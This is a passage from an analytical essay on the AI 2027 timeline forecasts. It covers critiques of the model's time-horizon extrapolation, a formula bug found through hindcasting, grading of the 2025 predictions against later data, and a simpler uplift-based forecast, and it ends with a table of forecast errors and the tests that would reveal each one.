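months. With a T of 4.5 and an α of 10%, that is 45 months. An α of 5% gives 90 months and one of 20% gives 22.5. The forecasters had fixed α at 10% without a range, although it strongly affects the date.

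T/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon. titotal reports that a Reddit user restarted the simulation from 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. The most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. That would be a consistent way to use the curve, but the published program didn't enforce it.

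The forecasters expected acceleration because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition. If developers can build one with finite computing power, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. titotal doubted that long tasks become easier for AI models, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. Even if the forecasters are right, their argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland later guessed that it would become substantial only for tasks of weeks to months, but the original curve accelerated from 15 minutes.

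titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

A perfect-model test on invented data shows why METR's record could not determine the shape of the trend. Suppose there are 11 AI models, as in METR's first chart, spread evenly over six years, and the typical error in each measured horizon is a factor of 1.5. One forecaster fits a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and another fits a line that may bend. The table gives their typical errors five years after the last measurement under two assumptions about the true trend.

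| Assumed truth | Straight line | Line that may bend |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons always double every 7 months | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 11 |
| The doubling time shrinks from 15 to 4.6 months over the six years and keeps shrinking | Factor of more than 500, too low | Factor of 11 |

Allowing a bend in the trend adds a large error when progress is steady, but ruling one out adds a far larger error when progress is accelerating. This supports the forecasters' decision to include both shapes, but it counts against their use of a single accelerating curve. Lifland added a range for α in the next version.

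#### Running the simulation backwards

titotal's most productive test was to run the model into the past. The simulation implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, but Jurkovic had guessed 3% to 30%. For the earlier period, it gave a research speed below 1, which means that AI was slowing research down before it could do much at all.

The forecasters traced this to a bug. Let x be the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, m₀ the present speed of research relative to research without AI, and m₁ the speed once a superhuman coder exists. The published code and the intended formula were

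published: speed = m₀^(1 − x) × m₁^x

intended: speed = 1 + (m₀ − 1)^(1 − x) × (m₁ − 1)^x

With an m₀ of 1.1 and an m₁ of 8.5, both formulas give the right speeds at the two ends. Halfway between them, the published formula gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. For past dates x is negative, and at x = −0.5 the published formula gives 0.4, which is impossible, while the intended one gives 1.01.

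Fixing this bug alone moved the median in the simple version nine months later. This fix and other corrections, some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still a serious possibility. The forecasters described such revisions as normal in a young field. They could have run this hindcast before publishing, and they acknowledged that it would have revealed the bug.

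After the fix, the accelerating curve matched METR's past measurements well, and the curve with a constant doubling time matched the three earliest measurements worse than before. Nobody had chosen the inputs to make the accelerating curve match, so its match is some evidence for acceleration, though the forecasters attributed much of the match to luck.

The two sides also disagreed about how closely a model should match the earliest data. METR had tested the oldest AI models on different, very short tasks, and the forecasters gave those results little weight, much as ice researchers distrust the record before 1979. titotal objected that the forecasters' chart left out GPT-3, at two seconds, but kept GPT-3.5, at eight, and that the curve looked worse with the missing points included. The commentary *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the work but argued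 that the demand for a close match went too far in several places.

#### Grading the forecast

AI 2027 made dated, numerical predictions, so its makers could grade them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Other ways of averaging gave 58% to 84%. SWE-bench Verified scores had risen 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

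The time horizon shows why forecasters need to choose the curve in advance. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times when measured against the chart that the forecasters had published. The chart's curve did not come from the simulation, and a coding error made it too steep in 2025. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had cited new AI models that fell close to this curve as mild support for their forecast. The forecasters later apologised for the error, but noted that a curve from the simulation would have made the same data look more favourable to them.

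In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. The two grades are not fully comparable, because the forecasters had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the missed SWE-bench prediction. But AI Futures Project argued that the February grade may have been too harsh, because the scenario had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which made the later gains look smaller than they were.

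Another prediction is now due. The February review said that a typical run matching the scenario's speed would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figures suggest an 80% horizon of only 5 to 6 hours, while extending its May measurement of about 3 hours at its current doubling time gives about 11 hours. The predicted horizon is therefore 11 to 22 times longer than these estimates, a delay of 12 to 16 months at METR's current pace. METR's newer tasks are harder, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

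By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. They used METR's November estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and much of its evidence is secret, so this measurement is less certain than the time horizon.

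In the original simulation, research sped up as time horizons grew. Horizons that are a year behind schedule while research is five months ahead do not fit that relationship. If researchers are automated in 2027, the scenario's date will be right, but the time-horizon model will have produced it for the wrong reasons, like the climate runs that matched the ice loss by simulating too much warming.

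A forecaster who converts every result into a pace of progress can also accommodate almost any outcome, because slower progress only moves the predicted date. Lifland and colleagues' new forecast is easier to refute. It will have failed if companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has held development back. If a government intervenes, the forecast could be impossible to score.

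#### A simpler successor

The August update adds a forecast with only three inputs. It concerns the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters measure progress by uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

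Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift U₀ of 2, an automated coder's uplift U₁ of 20 and a doubling time d of 5 months, which give a forecast of 21 months, or May 2028. Raising U₁ to 32, the value implied by the full model, adds 4 months, so this forecast is much less sensitive to the threshold than the one based on time horizons.

The present uplift from AI matters more. Anthropic's employees estimated it at a factor of 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, but programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part, which would bias the result downwards. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the forecast is 13 months for an uplift of 4 and 44 months for an uplift of 1.04. Better experiments could narrow this range, but no experiment could have shown whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months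 or 10 years.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs. The forecasters' dates have moved both earlier and later since 2025, which suggests that the forecasters respond to evidence. The size of the moves is also a useful measure of uncertainty. The update reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

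### Signs, data and waiting times

The table lists a test for each error in the sea ice forecasts. The waiting times are rough estimates for AI.

| Error | Sign to look for | Data needed | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing process | The forecast errs in the same direction after developers change how they train or use models | Training runs with and without the change; trials of AI's help with research | Weeks to months for training; a year or more for research |
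| Errors that cancel | Capability matches the forecast, but computing power or research speed does not | Spending, chip and compute records that do not rely on AI performance | At once for past years, then yearly |
| Tuning to the past | The fit is good on the data used and poor on later models or fresh tasks | A dated list of every choice and rejected curve; private new tasks | At once with a hindcast; 3 to 6 months with new AI models |
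| Shared assumptions | Several forecasts move together when someone revises one input | The inputs and methods behind each forecast | At once |
| Misread spread | Five or more of 20 independent outcomes fall outside the 90% ranges | Many short-term questions that one surprise cannot decide together | One to two years |
| Extending a trend | The date moves by years when the forecaster changes the first year of the fit or the shape of the curve | All the measurements with their errors, and several fitted curves | At once for the sensitivity; 7 to 20 months to detect a complete stop and 14 to 40 months for a halving of the pace |
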